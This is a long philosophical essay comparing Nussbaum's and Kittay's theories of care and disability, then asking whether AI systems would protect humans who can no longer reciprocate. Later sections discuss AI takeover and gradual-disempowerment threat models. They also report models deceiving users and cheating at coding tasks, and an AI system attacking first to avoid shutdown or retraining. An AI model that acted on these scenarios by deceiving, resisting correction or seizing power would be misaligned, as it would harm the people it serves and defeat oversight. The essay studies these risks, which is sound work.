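Nussbaum and Kittay differ over freedom. Nussbaum reads Kittay as wanting a state that acts as a universal mother and values security far above liberty. She contrasts Sesha with her own nephew Arthur, who has Asperger's and Tourette's syndromes and could talk all day about the theory of relativity, and with Jamie Bérubé, a boy with Down syndrome. Arthur and Jamie need different kinds of schooling, and both need help to become adults who make their own choices. Nussbaum thinks that even Sesha needs some freedom, such as space to exchange love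 and enjoy light and sound without being confined or mocked. She also notes that most of the policies Kittay supports are ordinary liberal ones. In *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability* (2011), Kittay replies that the emphasis on choice leaves out people whose impairments make choosing difficult. She accepts that capability theory avoids some of the problems of contract theories, but thinks it still needs an ethic of care as a supplement.

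The theories also differ if Sesha's carer of twenty years wants to leave. On Nussbaum's view, the carer is a citizen with her own claim to the ten capabilities, including a real choice of work. If a replacement keeps Sesha above the threshold, nobody has wronged Sesha. Kittay does not ask carers to sacrifice themselves either, but for her the chief moral harm is breaking valued connections. Sesha therefore loses something even if the replacement is excellent, which gives Kittay a stronger reason to support spending on pay and time off that would make the carer willing to stay.

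Nussbaum and care ethicists would also disagree about a cure. Nussbaum wrote in *Frontiers of Justice* that if doctors could bring Sesha up to the capabilities threshold, society should pay for it, because being able to function in the ways on Nussbaum's list is good for any human being. A care ethicist has no such list to aim for, and would first ask how the treatment would affect the pleasures and attachments Sesha already has.

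### Care and control

Many disabled people distrust the idea of care. The British Council of Organisations of Disabled People complained that the notion that they need to be "looked after" had turned many of its members into passive recipients of professional help. Judy Heumann, a founder of the Independent Living Movement, held that independence means making one's own decisions, and that a person can do this even when someone else does the physical work.

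Kittay answers that this treats the assistant as an instrument of someone else's independence, so that one group escapes subordination by passing it to another. She adds that independence cannot be the source of dignity for people like her daughter, Sesha. She is right about Sesha, but a paralysed lawyer who wants an assistant to follow his instructions may find it intrusive to have an affectionate carer with her own ideas about his needs. Nussbaum's emphasis on choice suits him better.

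### Whether care favours those nearby

If care is attention to a particular person, people will give more of it to their own children than to strangers. Santa Clara University's *Care Ethics* gives the example of one's mother, whom nobody else could replace. One objection is that a person with no relatives might then have nobody with a duty to her. This objection concerns justification, because it holds that care ethics is wrong about whom we owe help, even if people also feel less for strangers.

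Kittay replies that people can care for strangers, though affection makes it easier, and that supporting caring relationships is a major purpose of society. Everyone had a mother, so everyone belongs to the network of these relationships. She has extended the argument across borders, because women from poor countries often leave their own children for years to look after dependents in rich countries. A country that supported its citizens' caring in ways that harmed these women would deny them a right it recognised for its own citizens.

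This reply can protect Nora, but through a general rule about what everyone is owed, which is close to a principle of justice. Kittay accepts this, since she now regards justice and care as complementary. Her reply works less well for an ox, or for people who will be born two centuries from now, with whom nobody alive can have a caring relationship. Nussbaum's theory does not require a caring relationship, so a farm animal that no human has ever been fond of has the same claim as a pet of the same species.

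### The dispute over cognitive disability and moral status

A harder problem for both theories comes from Jeff McMahan and Peter Singer, who think that an individual's moral status depends largely on its own psychological capacities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* describes how people with cognitive disabilities became test cases. Many people justify experiments on animals by saying that animals lack self-consciousness and practical rationality. But some humans lack these capacities too, and almost nobody thinks we may experiment on them, so the lack of these capacities cannot justify the experiments on animals.

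According to McMahan's *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), the philosophers who introduced the comparison between animals and severely cognitively disabled humans took it as settled that these humans are inviolable. They used the comparison to show that common beliefs about animals were inconsistent. McMahan would revise common beliefs about both, raising the status of animals and lowering that of the most severely disabled humans to some degree.

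Kittay rejects the assumption that moral status depends only on an individual's own capacities. She thinks that social relationships, such as being someone's daughter, are part of what gives a human being moral status. McMahan can answer that these relationships give a mother special reasons to care for her child but give a stranger none. Kittay replies that a mother cannot look after her child properly unless strangers also recognise the child's worth, since they run the schools, hospitals and buses the child needs. This shows why the mother needs their recognition, but strangers could still ask whether the child's worth is real.

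Vehmas and Curtis take a middle position in *Profound Intellectual Disability and the Bestowment View of Moral Status*. They argue that some humans who may not be persons count morally through their relations to people who are persons. This view has to explain why Nora, who has no relatives, counts as much as Sesha, and why a much-loved dog does not.

Kittay also doubts that philosophers know enough about the people they discuss. Singer had written that parents could not expect a child with Down syndrome to chat about the latest Woody Allen film. Michael Bérubé, whose son Jamie has Down syndrome, recounts his reply in *More untimely stuff about disability* (Crooked Timber, 2008). At a 2008 conference that Singer and McMahan attended, he said that he and Jamie had been discussing the film *Babe*, and whether it is right to eat animals, for five years. The example shows how badly a diagnosis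 can mislead, but it does not help someone who really has no more self-awareness than a pig. McMahan thinks such humans certainly exist, since a seven-month fetus may be conscious yet have less developed capacities than a chimpanzee.

Nussbaum's theory faces the problem in another form, because she bases her list of capabilities on what is typical of a species. Philosophy Now's *Frontiers of Justice* concludes from this that a human life without any practical reason would fall short of full dignity. Nussbaum meant the list to show what society owes Sesha, but it also seems to rank her life below other people's. Nussbaum replies that the human norm is the right one for Sesha because she will flourish or fail to flourish among humans. A chimpanzee that cannot speak can still live fully among chimpanzees, but Sesha has no other community to join.

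McMahan gives an example against using species as the standard. Suppose scientists gave a newborn chimpanzee a treatment that let it develop the mind of a ten-year-old child, and brain damage later reduced its mind to that of a normal chimpanzee. It would have suffered a serious misfortune, even though it met the norm for its species. Species membership therefore cannot be the whole measure of what an individual has lost. Nussbaum could keep the norm as a practical guide to what most humans need, but then it would not explain why Sesha matters more than an animal with similar capacities, if she does.

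*Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive Disability Ethics and Policies* concludes that both sides of the dispute ultimately rest on deeply held convictions about who belongs among moral equals. That seems fair. It does not put Kittay at a disadvantage to McMahan, whose claim that only psychological capacities count also needs a defence.

### What justifies the list

Gauthier can justify a rule to a sceptic by showing that it is in the sceptic's interest, but Nussbaum has to explain why everybody is owed these ten capabilities and not others. Her list rests on dignity, which Philosophy Now criticises her for not defining clearly. Kao, in *Feminism Embraces the Sewing Machine*, explains Nussbaum's answer that the justification is political, not metaphysical. People with different religions and philosophies can endorse the list for their own reasons, revise it, and put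 it into practice in different ways.

Agreement among citizens is a sensible test for a constitution, but Nora cannot take part in that agreement, just as she could not sign a contract. Her place on the list therefore depends on whether the others think she belongs there. Nussbaum would say they ought to, but that claim rests on the judgment that Nora has dignity, not on the agreement.

Animals make the difficulty worse, because many reasonable people deny that animals have rights. *Animal sentience and the capabilities approach to justice*, an essay on Nussbaum's 2023 book, explores the tension between a strong defence of animal rights and a liberalism that tolerates a range of reasonable views. Scientists are also unsure which animals are sentient, so no one knows how many have claims. A contributor to OpenGlobalRights' *Justice for Animals* objects that Nussbaum's book lacks a consistent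 set of principles for practical questions. Such principles are hard to find because, for example, a lion cannot live as lions typically do without thwarting a zebra's striving.

### Whether the powerful would comply

One objection is that someone could accept everything Kittay and Nussbaum say about what is owed to Sesha and still have no motive to pay for it. Kittay reminds healthy adults that others looked after them as babies, but nobody can take that care back if they refuse to support carers now. Nussbaum drops the assumption that people agree to principles only for their own advantage, and admits that her theory requires them to have a good deal of sympathy.

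Both philosophers can answer that a duty still holds when powerful people ignore it. Slave owners' indifference did not make slavery just. Only someone who agrees with Gauthier that moral reasons must appeal to self-interest will count powerful people's refusal to help against the theory itself. For everyone else, the refusal is a practical problem, though a serious one for the people who need help.

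In practice, Nussbaum wants to change what people can imagine. She thinks citizens who regard one another mainly as partners in a bargain will never see much value in people with permanent disabilities, and she praises Bérubé's book about Jamie for letting readers know him as a particular child. For animals she appeals to wonder, as Asterisk's *The Virtue of Wonder* describes. Levi (2024), a political scientist, suggests that because nearly everyone gives or needs care at some time, care could unite people who take responsibility even for strangers unlikely to reciprocate, though only under certain conditions. Imagination can also make people unfair to those they have not pictured, as in Batson's waiting-list experiment.

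Carers have somewhat more power than the people they look after, because they can vote, organise and withdraw their work. But a strike hurts dependents first, so many carers are unwilling to strike. Kittay wanted the United States government to restore and expand Aid to Families with Dependent Children, a programme that gave money to poor parents raising children. Congress had abolished it in 1996, and the mothers who relied on it had too little political power to prevent that.

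## Is concern for non-reciprocators a convergent abstraction?

Kittay's point that everyone is some mother's child can move only beings that somebody raised. Other agents might still come to care about non-reciprocators if that concern had a source available to all of them. Concern for the helpless could be like the fact that three and two make five, which any intelligent being that counts things can discover, or like the enjoyment of sugar, which requires suitable ancestors.

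### Natural abstractions

AI researchers discuss this kind of convergence as the natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth proposed. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post that disputes the hypothesis, describes it as the claim that some compact summaries of the world are natural, meaning that a wide variety of minds should arrive at them, whatever their history, because of how the world is structured.

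In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) worked out when one agent can be sure that its concepts will translate into another's. A latent is a variable that an agent uses to explain what it observes. It is a natural latent if it meets two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Mediation means that the parts of a system carry no further information about one another once the variable is known. Redundancy means that each part alone is enough to work out the variable.

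The temperature of a gas meets both conditions, at least approximately. If the gas in a sealed flask has settled to a single temperature, someone who does not know that temperature can learn about the right half of the gas by measuring the left half, because fast molecules on one side make fast molecules on the other more likely. Once she knows the temperature, further details of the left half do not help her predict the right. She could find the temperature from either half alone.

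Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about the flask but may explain them differently. Alice uses temperature. Bob can use any variable that accounts for the whole connection between the halves. Either half alone determines the temperature, so the temperature is part of what connects them. Bob can therefore always calculate the temperature from his own variable.

Alice would lose this guarantee if she tracked the temperature together with the position of one molecule on the left, because Bob might explain everything by the state of the right half, which does not reveal where that molecule is. Wentworth and Lorell prove that, under these assumptions, natural latents are the only variables that Alice can be sure Bob could reconstruct. They also show that the result survives small errors, which is necessary for it to apply outside mathematics.

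The proof covers only agents who agree in their predictions about the same things, and many systems have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell expect minds with limited capacity to use natural latents often where these exist, but they offer this as an intuition, without proof.

### What a concept of concern would summarise

Pain might be a rough natural latent for someone looking after Nora, the imagined woman with a profound cognitive disability. Her cries and her racing pulse tend to occur together because pain causes both, and a nurse could often infer the pain from either sign. Very different agents who had to predict Nora's behaviour might therefore share a concept of her pain. They could share it without being concerned for her, since a torturer could use the same concept.

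Concern for the helpless is a trait of the people who help, and it fits the two conditions less well. If a villager has such concern, she will probably be kind to a stranger's baby and to a dying man. But neither act is reliable evidence of it, since she may feed the baby because of its round face and sit with the man because her neighbours are watching. The concern also doesn't explain everything that connects her acts. Her kindness to babies also predicts kindness to puppies, through a response to infant features that has little to do with dying men.

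Parental feeling, signalling and insurance are different causes of similar behaviour, so a careful learner might form several concepts where English has one. A learner in a world where nobody helped the helpless would have no such behaviour to explain.

### Having the concept, adopting the norm and being moved

The claim that other minds would converge on concern for the helpless could mean that they would form the concept of such concern, adopt it as a norm, or be moved by it to help. A swindler who runs a fake children's charity has the concept without the motive, since he must understand why people give to helpless children in order to defraud donors.

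The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar distinction in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022). People model their community's norms to predict what will make others angry, and they may also internalise a norm, so that they follow it without outside incentives. He suggests that psychopaths might model norms more or less normally but lack the internalised motives.

Bostrom calls one route to such a motive "intrinsification", in which something that reliably leads to later reward may come to matter to a person for its own sake. He thinks particular emotions and biases help this happen in humans. An agent without those emotions and biases could learn every human norm without coming to care about any.

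An AI system could also represent a value without pursuing it. *Convergence of abstractions* proposes that, if a system has an accurate internal representation of human values, engineers could build an optimiser around it that "points" to this representation as its target. This step would be unnecessary if representing a value were enough to make a system pursue it.

In Bostrom's account, norms develop through open or unspoken agreement, with powerful people and coalitions having more say. A group may still adopt a norm without foreseeing its consequences. "Help anyone in need!" might benefit a group at first but demand much more once it meets many outsiders it could help. Agents with better foresight could include an exception from the start.

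Some taxpayers follow a norm of helping without caring about those it protects. The dolphin that adopted a young whale did care about the whale but, as far as anyone knows, had no such norm.

### Agents without kin, young or peers

Some mechanisms that may produce concern in humans could also work in agents that never had relatives or young. Fewer would work in an agent that also had no peers, meaning others of roughly equal power.

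| Source of concern | Without kin or young | Without peers as well |
|---|---|---|
| Parental feeling | No | No |
| Signalling to possible partners | Yes, if others can choose partners | No |
| Insurance | Yes, if a helper may later need help | Only while something stronger might exist |
| Rules too coarse to exclude non-reciprocators | Yes, if checking who can repay takes effort | Only as a leftover habit |
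| Reasoning by consistency | Only if some concern is already present | Only if some concern is already present |
| Learning from human writing | The concept, and possibly the motive | The concept, and possibly the motive |

In a December 2025 talk, published as *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that competition among many agents favours cooperation, and can produce values much like ours if the agents have roughly equal power, can gain from dealing with one another, and remember how others behaved. They must also lack the computing power to work out exactly when betrayal would benefit them. Coarse rules such as "do not steal" let them avoid that calculation.

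A rule of this kind can protect someone who will never reciprocate. Suppose helping an injured neighbour takes 3 units, and nine in ten such neighbours recover and later return 10, while the tenth never does. An agent who helps them all gains an average of 6 units per neighbour. An agent who first checks each neighbour's prospects, and helps only those who will recover, gains an average of 6.3 minus the effort of checking. If checking takes more than 0.3 units, the agent does better by helping everyone.

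This source of concern requires neither offspring nor emotions, so it could arise in many kinds of agents. But it weakens as agents get better at predicting who will repay. If checking whether a neighbour will repay took an effort of 0.1, an agent would do better to check and not help the tenth neighbour.

### Soares's case against natural niceness

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, argues in *Niceness is unnatural* that even agents who need partners are unlikely to become kind. He is responding to the hope that AI systems trained among other agents will make kindness one of their basic goals. Human history partly supports this hope. Sociopaths have not displaced everyone else, apparently because people can often detect partners who do not care about them.

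Soares replies that kindness helped our ancestors by winning them trust and allies, and that an agent could win these in other ways, such as by building a record of honesty, letting others inspect its reasoning, or merging with its allies. This argument is especially strong for non-reciprocators, because such an agent could gain the same advantages and still have no reason to feed a paralysed stranger.

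An agent that adopted some of its partners' goals would still have to decide how far to adopt them, how long to be patient and how to guard against cheats. Soares thinks a very different mind would decide differently, and that people might not recognise the result as niceness. He also suspects that humans model themselves and other people with the same mental machinery, which would explain why imagining someone else's pain can hurt. An AI system that used separate machinery to model itself and others might respond to the same training without developing empathy.

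His remaining argument concerns agents that examine their own goals. An AI system might notice that it is kind to a person smiling at its camera but not to distant people it cannot see. It could remove the inconsistency by extending its kindness to the distant people or by giving up kindness altogether. Singer's argument from consistency leaves the same choice open.

Soares concedes that his particular examples are implausible, but uses them to argue that small differences between minds can lead to very different goals. This is a good reason not to take kindness for granted, but we can't infer from it how often kindness would arise, which depends on facts about minds that nobody has yet been able to study.

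One reply is that niceness may still be a natural abstraction in an environment of mainly human minds. Soares could then be right about aliens, but AI systems would be a harder case. They have no primate ancestors, but they learn largely from what humans have written. Millidge thinks this makes abstract values such as kindness and justice easier for them to learn than human drives, because people have put those values into words.

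### Whether recent models have grasped what is good

In the 2026 exchange *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, Alfour and davidad disagree about what language models have learned from that writing. Davidad, the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, thinks that at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the leading models stopped merely mirroring human values and grasped a natural abstraction of good. In his view, the most efficient way for a system to become good at strategy is to learn nearly all human concepts and make them more coherent, which would also give it an understanding of good.

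He accepts that models still often try to deceive their users, and compares them to a calculus student who understands differentiation but makes mistakes in an exam. Later in the dialogue, he blames much of the deception on training that rewarded models for cheating at coding tasks. His comparison works if the models are trying to be good and failing. A commenter raised the possibility that a model might know what good means "but not care", and the comparison works less well in that case.

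Gabriel Alfour, whose own projects aim to slow AI development, replies that neither humans nor models have found a natural abstraction of good. He thinks our moral judgment is most reliable close to ordinary experience and fails badly outside it. He thinks models are even more confused because their answers to moral questions contradict one another and depend heavily on the wording. He adds that a model can more easily learn what people think is good than what is good.

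The two men's brief discussion of abortion gives Alfour some support. davidad held that ending a pregnancy has almost no moral weight in the first weeks and extreme weight once the fetus could survive independently. Alfour rejected the first claim and doubted the second, since most babies could not survive without their parents either. A fetus cannot reciprocate, and the two men did not converge on how much moral concern it deserves, even though their minds are far more like each other's than like an alien's.

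davidad's evidence also comes largely from long conversations with models. Alfour objects that a person who spends a thousand hours with any partner absorbs its associations and tastes, so agreement at the end of that time proves little. davidad accepts that such exposure changes people, and recommends that some people stay away from models so that they can judge independently. Ivan Vendrov, in *Ivan Vendrov’s Shortform*, who thinks davidad understands the dangers of AI better than almost anyone, found the dialogue "quite strange".

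Similarities among models are weak evidence too. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that in a few studies, more powerful models represented the world more similarly than weaker ones. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* describes how researchers at the Swiss university questioned what the similarity scores meant and found a more complex picture. Even if the scores are sound, language models learn from much the same human writing, so they could share a concept of good that a learner without that writing would never form.

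### Agreement that fails under pressure

Kulveit (2026), in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, argues that learners with similar data, aims and limits come to share concepts, much as sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies from very different ancestors because both need to swim fast. Octopuses hunt in the same sea but have quite different bodies, because they have no spine. These shared concepts, called convergent abstractions, can be real and useful, but learners may lose them if their design or training changes.

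Jan Kulveit of Charles University in Prague expects aliens to share our arithmetic, geometry and rough idea of an object. An atom-by-atom description of an apple would need about 10²⁵ variables, but a few are enough to describe its position and motion. Aliens of roughly our size might also have concepts of containers, tools and markets. He would expect them to have concepts such as promises and smiles if they studied Earth or learned from human data. He does not discuss where concern for the helpless would fall, but it seems to belong in the same group as promises.

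A commenter on Kulveit's post objects that the contrast with natural abstractions is unclear, since wings evolved repeatedly only because of the physics of flight. Another says the pressures that matter are the nearly universal ones to predict well and save resources, and guesses that different kinds of agents would not reliably converge on the concept "good". The two kinds of abstraction may therefore differ in degree, depending on how many pressures learners must share. A third commenter thinks human cultures share ideas like "good" because humans are social primates who live in large groups of mostly unrelated members. Intelligent insects with a very different social life might not share them.

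Kulveit mainly worries that shared concepts can diverge when someone optimises hard for them. Image classifiers label ordinary photographs of apples as people would, yet a change that people barely notice can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster. Fort and colleagues reduced the problem by training classifiers to label images consistently at several resolutions. To fool these classifiers, an attacker had to make changes that people could also recognise, such as giving a cloud a dark outline to make it look like a snowy mountain. Whether the classifiers' labels matched people's therefore depended on a design choice as well as on the photographs.

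The same could happen with concern for the helpless. An AI system's concept of good care might match ours except for one plan in 10,000, which it rates above all the others. Such a plan might keep patients so heavily sedated that they never cry. If the system considers ten plans, it has about a 0.1% chance of encountering a bad one. If it considers 100,000 and picks the one it rates highest, it will almost certainly choose a bad one. Kulveit does not know whether the moral concepts of current models are natural or only convergent.

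### When nobody else has any power

A change in who holds power could also expose a difference between two concepts of good. Alfour asked whether a system that grasps the natural abstraction of good is the same as one that can be trusted with unilateral power, so that good things would follow if it became dictator of the world. davidad answered that the two overlap a lot but are not equivalent. He thinks good is fundamentally about conduct among many agents with different interests, and that being a dictator is easier in some ways and harder in others.

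Everyone else is a non-reciprocator to a dictator who needs and fears no one. Among agents of similar power, one that values only the gains from cooperation behaves much like one that cares about others, as the farmer did while he still needed his labourer. We would be able to tell which of the two a system was only if it had unilateral power.

davidad's idea of good may still include beings with no power. Vals and davidad, in *LLM alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, a second dialogue, discuss his expectation that improved models will more likely than not benefit "humanity and all beings". But good conduct among agents who can answer back is poor evidence for this, since either motive would produce it.

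In the first dialogue, davidad also doubts that any single system will dominate, because Claude runs in millions of copies and none has much advantage over the rest. Millidge points out that a coalition can restrain an agent stronger than any other but not stronger than all the others together. But a coalition protects those who can join it. Humans have long restrained one another in this way, but this has done little for the animals they farm.

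### What would count for each view

The best evidence for a natural abstraction would come from experiments on artificial agents trained without human data. Researchers could train populations of these agents in simulated worlds that differed in whether agents had young, chose their partners or could become weak. If nearly every population formed an internal variable for "needs help and can never repay", the concept would look natural. If the variable appeared only where agents had young or chose partners, that would support Kulveit. If the agents learned to trust one another by other means and left the helpless alone, that would support Soares. To test whether the agents helped out of concern, researchers could remove every reward for helping and see whether the help continued.

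Kulveit's worry about optimisation is easier to test in existing models. A researcher could search for the scenarios that a model rates as showing the most concern for a helpless person, then show them to people. If people saw devoted care in them, the model's concept would have held up under optimisation. If the scenarios involved patients drugged into silence, the agreement on ordinary cases would have been superficial.

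Researchers could test Soares's argument about reflection by starting models of different designs with the same inconsistency, kindness to people who are present and neglect of those who are absent, and letting the models revise their own principles many times. If nearly all of them extended the kindness to absent people, that would count against his argument. Because models trained on human writing can reproduce the answer people admire, the researchers would also have to check what the models did when kindness used up resources they needed for a task.

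As evidence of moral convergence, Alfour would want to see common solutions to long-running disputes such as abortion and euthanasia, reliable ways of solving coordination problems, and an analysis of morality that makes sense to people he and davidad both consider experts. He would not count agreement that people had merely absorbed from language models. davidad predicts that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas will have cleared up by 2032.

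Progress of this kind would mainly be evidence about the concept and the norm. But davidad also expects people to learn how to keep moral behaviour stable without retribution or guilt, which bears on the motive. Non-reciprocators cannot retaliate, so an agent that felt no guilt about harming them would need another reason to treat them well.

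## Would AI systems protect humans who can no longer reciprocate?

If AI systems came to need nothing from people, no human would have anything to offer them in return for good treatment. The argument that people would then be unprotected has four steps.

1. Norms based only on the gains from cooperation protect those who can contribute something or retaliate.
2. AI systems may become able to do without human work and to overcome human resistance.
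3. People would then have nothing to contribute and no way to retaliate.
4. Norms based only on the gains from cooperation would therefore not protect people.

The argument does not imply that AI systems would want to harm anyone, just as the farmer who diverted the stream had nothing against his labourer's daughter. One can resist the conclusion by arguing that people will always have something to offer AI systems, or that the systems will have some other reason to treat people well.

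### How long people would have something to offer

Someone who thinks morality evolved to support cooperation might expect AI systems that deal with one another to develop rules against killing, theft and lying, much as human societies did. Those rules might also cover people for as long as people are useful partners. But a self-sufficient group has less reason to cooperate with outsiders. Japan, for example, cut off most foreign trade under the Tokugawa shoguns. AI systems that could supply all their own needs might apply their rules only to one another.

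In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law could help cooperation last. An AI system is now the property of the company that made it, and the company has reason to shut down or retrain a system whose goals differ from the company's. A capable system that expects this has a reason to attack first, and people who foresee the attack have a reason to act before the system does. Salib and Goldstein would give such systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have.

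In their model, each side gets 3,000 if both keep the peace and 1,000 if both attack. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Contracts let the two sides make small exchanges worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained more than 5,000, so trading is better than attacking.

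The model doesn't account for agents valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that doing so would generally only increase the number of exchanges needed for trade to be better than attacking. But an agent that valued each exchange 0.1% less than the one before could never gain more than 3,000 by trading, so it would do better to attack. Trading is better only if this discount is below 0.06% per exchange. With billions of exchanges a year, the discount on each might well be that small, but both sides must still expect trade to continue for a long time. If they knew when it would end, cooperation could break down, as support between generations did when people knew who would be last.

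Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases each side could still trade and fight, so the evidence doesn't show what happens when one side can do neither.

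Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights would not protect people who had nothing to offer. AI systems would then do best to seize what people owned. People could sell land and other resources, but only once, so their safety in the long run would depend on their work. Salib and Goldstein think human work could stay valuable even if AI systems became better at everything. They give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still gains by paying Betty $300 to do them, because she can earn $500 from legal work in that time.

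Alice gains from hiring Betty because there is only one Alice. If she could make a copy of herself to do the taxes for $10, she would pay Betty no more than $10. AI systems can run as many copies as they have chips and electricity for, so people might find work only at wages too low to live on. A powerful agent could also take Betty's office instead of trading with her. If it were purely selfish, it would trade only if her work was worth more than what it could make with the space and energy she used.

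In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein suggest that people might stay safe for longer by building a mechanism that would destroy valuable resources if AI systems took over. This would give people some power to retaliate, like the labourer who could threaten the crop, but only until AI systems learned to disable the mechanism.

*Against Coercion* (2026) also proposes legal personhood for AI, including the right to own the computers an AI system runs on and its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It argues that AI systems would keep to such a contract because it would protect them from one another as well as from people. This gives AI systems a reason to want property law even if they have no use for human work. But they could adopt a law that protected only AI systems, just as human property law protects farmers and treats their oxen as property.

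### Institutions that stop needing people

AI systems might gain control without seizing it, because companies and governments might hand it to them. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between companies and between armies would favour AI systems that gain power in ways that harm people.

Suppose one group of AI systems doubles its resources every year. A second group does the same, but each year it first gives 1% of its resources to people it does not need. After a century, the second group will have only about 37% as much as the first. If it gave away a millionth each year instead, it would have 99.99% as much. Competition could therefore eliminate larger gifts while having almost no effect on very small ones.

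Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over society even if no AI system ever rebelled. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because neither can function without human work. About 60% of US economic output pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI systems did the work, less money would reach people, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to give its citizens a say.

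People might still live comfortably for a time on investments or state payments. They would then be like Heath's retirees, who depend on workers to honour their claims. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a worse outcome, in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people cannot afford necessities, even though the economy is rich.

Countries that live on oil revenue provide a partial test, because their governments depend less on taxing citizens' work. Equatorial Guinea became one of Africa's richest countries per head after it began exporting oil in the 1990s, yet most of its people stayed poor. Kuwait gives its citizens free health care and many public jobs, but far less to the foreign workers who make up most of its population. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it invests much of the revenue for future generations. The political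 scientist Michael Ross reported in 2001 that oil tends to make countries less democratic. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reported no such effect after following countries over long periods.

So governments that can do without their people's taxes do not always neglect them. Norway's example suggests that institutions built before the oil money arrives can last. But Norway still needs Norwegians as officials, soldiers and police, and Kuwait's rulers have reason to fear angry citizens. An AI-run economy could remove these kinds of dependence too, so the success of some oil states is only limited reassurance.

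*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while companies and governments still needed many people, people would keep much of their influence.

### How much kindness would be enough

An AI system that gained nothing from people might still spare them if it cared about them slightly. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued this in an online exchange with Nate Soares, who had argued that niceness is unnatural. Christiano described kindness as caring about whatever weak agents happen to exist and helping them get what they want. He thinks humanity would give much more than a millionth of its resources to such kindness, and he would be surprised if AI systems gave less than a trillionth.

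If an agent captured all of the Sun's energy and gave people a trillionth of it, they would have about 20 times as much energy as they use today. But they would have far less than the sunlight that now reaches the Earth, which is nearly half a billionth of the Sun's output. An agent willing to give up a billionth could leave the Earth's sunlight alone. Christiano thinks people would not have to die at this level of kindness.

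Christiano's main evidence is that humans, the only minds of this kind we have observed, have some concern for weak agents. Soares and others attribute human kindness to many accidents of our history. Christiano replies that if so many different things made humans kinder, other minds probably have some of their own sources of kindness. AI systems also learn to imitate people who are kind, and their developers reward them for appearing kind. He adds that there is little selection against very small amounts of kindness, which fits the example of the AI systems that gave away a millionth.

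Soares agrees that people might well enjoy their future if an AI system spent a trillionth of its resources giving them what they want in exactly the right way. But he thinks an AI system could satisfy a weak being's preferences in many other ways. It might grant people foolish wishes that ruin them, and he asks whether one that set out to satisfy a baby would let it grow up. He also doubts that humans have the kind of kindness Christiano describes. He thinks that if people met a young alien civilisation, they would try to teach it friendship instead of giving it what it wanted.

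Christiano answers that ordinary kindness includes asking others what they want. If people tried to help some creatures and the creatures hated it, most people would try something else. This seems right about most people, and it makes kindness a less precise target than Soares suggests. But asking is a weaker safeguard if the helper is much more intelligent than the person it asks. Soares worries that people might accept each of a series of changes and end up with an outcome they would never have chosen. The exchange made Soares somewhat more willing to believe that an AI system would keep people alive and alter them to suit itself.

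Slight kindness may also be too weak to outweigh fear. Suppose an agent would give up a billionth of its resources to keep people alive, but thinks that if it spares them, they have a one-in-a-million chance of defeating it and taking everything. Its expected loss is a thousand times what it is willing to give up, so it will not spare them. Slight kindness would therefore protect people only once they were almost completely harmless, whereas in bargaining the power to do harm protected the labourer. People might be in most danger when they still posed some risk to an AI system but could no longer deter it. Christiano himself puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

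### Parental feeling and the opinion of other AI systems

In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate known for his work on neural networks, proposed building maternal instincts into AI systems. He said a mother and her baby are the only example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Such instincts could suit the care of humans who can no longer reciprocate, because maternal care doesn't depend on repayment. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton's framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Yann LeCun was more sympathetic and wanted developers to build in both empathy and obedience to humans.

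Li's worry resembles disabled people's objections to carers who take control. A good mother expects her child to become independent, but people might never catch up with AI systems. Human maternal care sometimes fails, as infanticide shows, so copying it exactly would not be enough. Engineers could try to leave out the conditions under which it fails, but they would first need a reliable way to give an AI system any instinct.

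Others hope that AI systems will care for people as children care for their parents. *Will AI treat us as its “parents”?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this unlikely. The young care for their parents in only a few species of mammals and birds. According to the page, such care probably evolved in humans because grown children could help raise their siblings, and old people could still pass on knowledge and look after grandchildren. AI systems have no siblings or grandchildren to benefit. Glascock found that even among humans, such care often ended once old people became decrepit.

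According to the page, filial feeling in an AI system might itself be dangerous. A system could value something that only resembles love for its parents, and keep people alive against their will or make the last generation comfortable while preventing it from having children.

AI systems might also treat people well because other AI systems were watching. Companies replace their models often, so any system could expect to become the weaker party before long. If it saw another system discard people who were no longer useful, it could reasonably fear the same treatment and refuse to work with that system. This gives AI systems a motive to treat the weak well, like the agents in the earlier example who spare the weak for fear of the strong, but no agent has to act as a judge.

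People would have one advantage over many other beings who cannot reciprocate, because humanity built the first AI systems. A rule that protected everyone who had once contributed might cover them, though it would not clearly cover people born later. AI systems might instead make a rule that protected only outdated AI systems. If AI systems could inspect one another's goals directly, they would have less need to judge one another by how they treated people.

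### How current models treat animals

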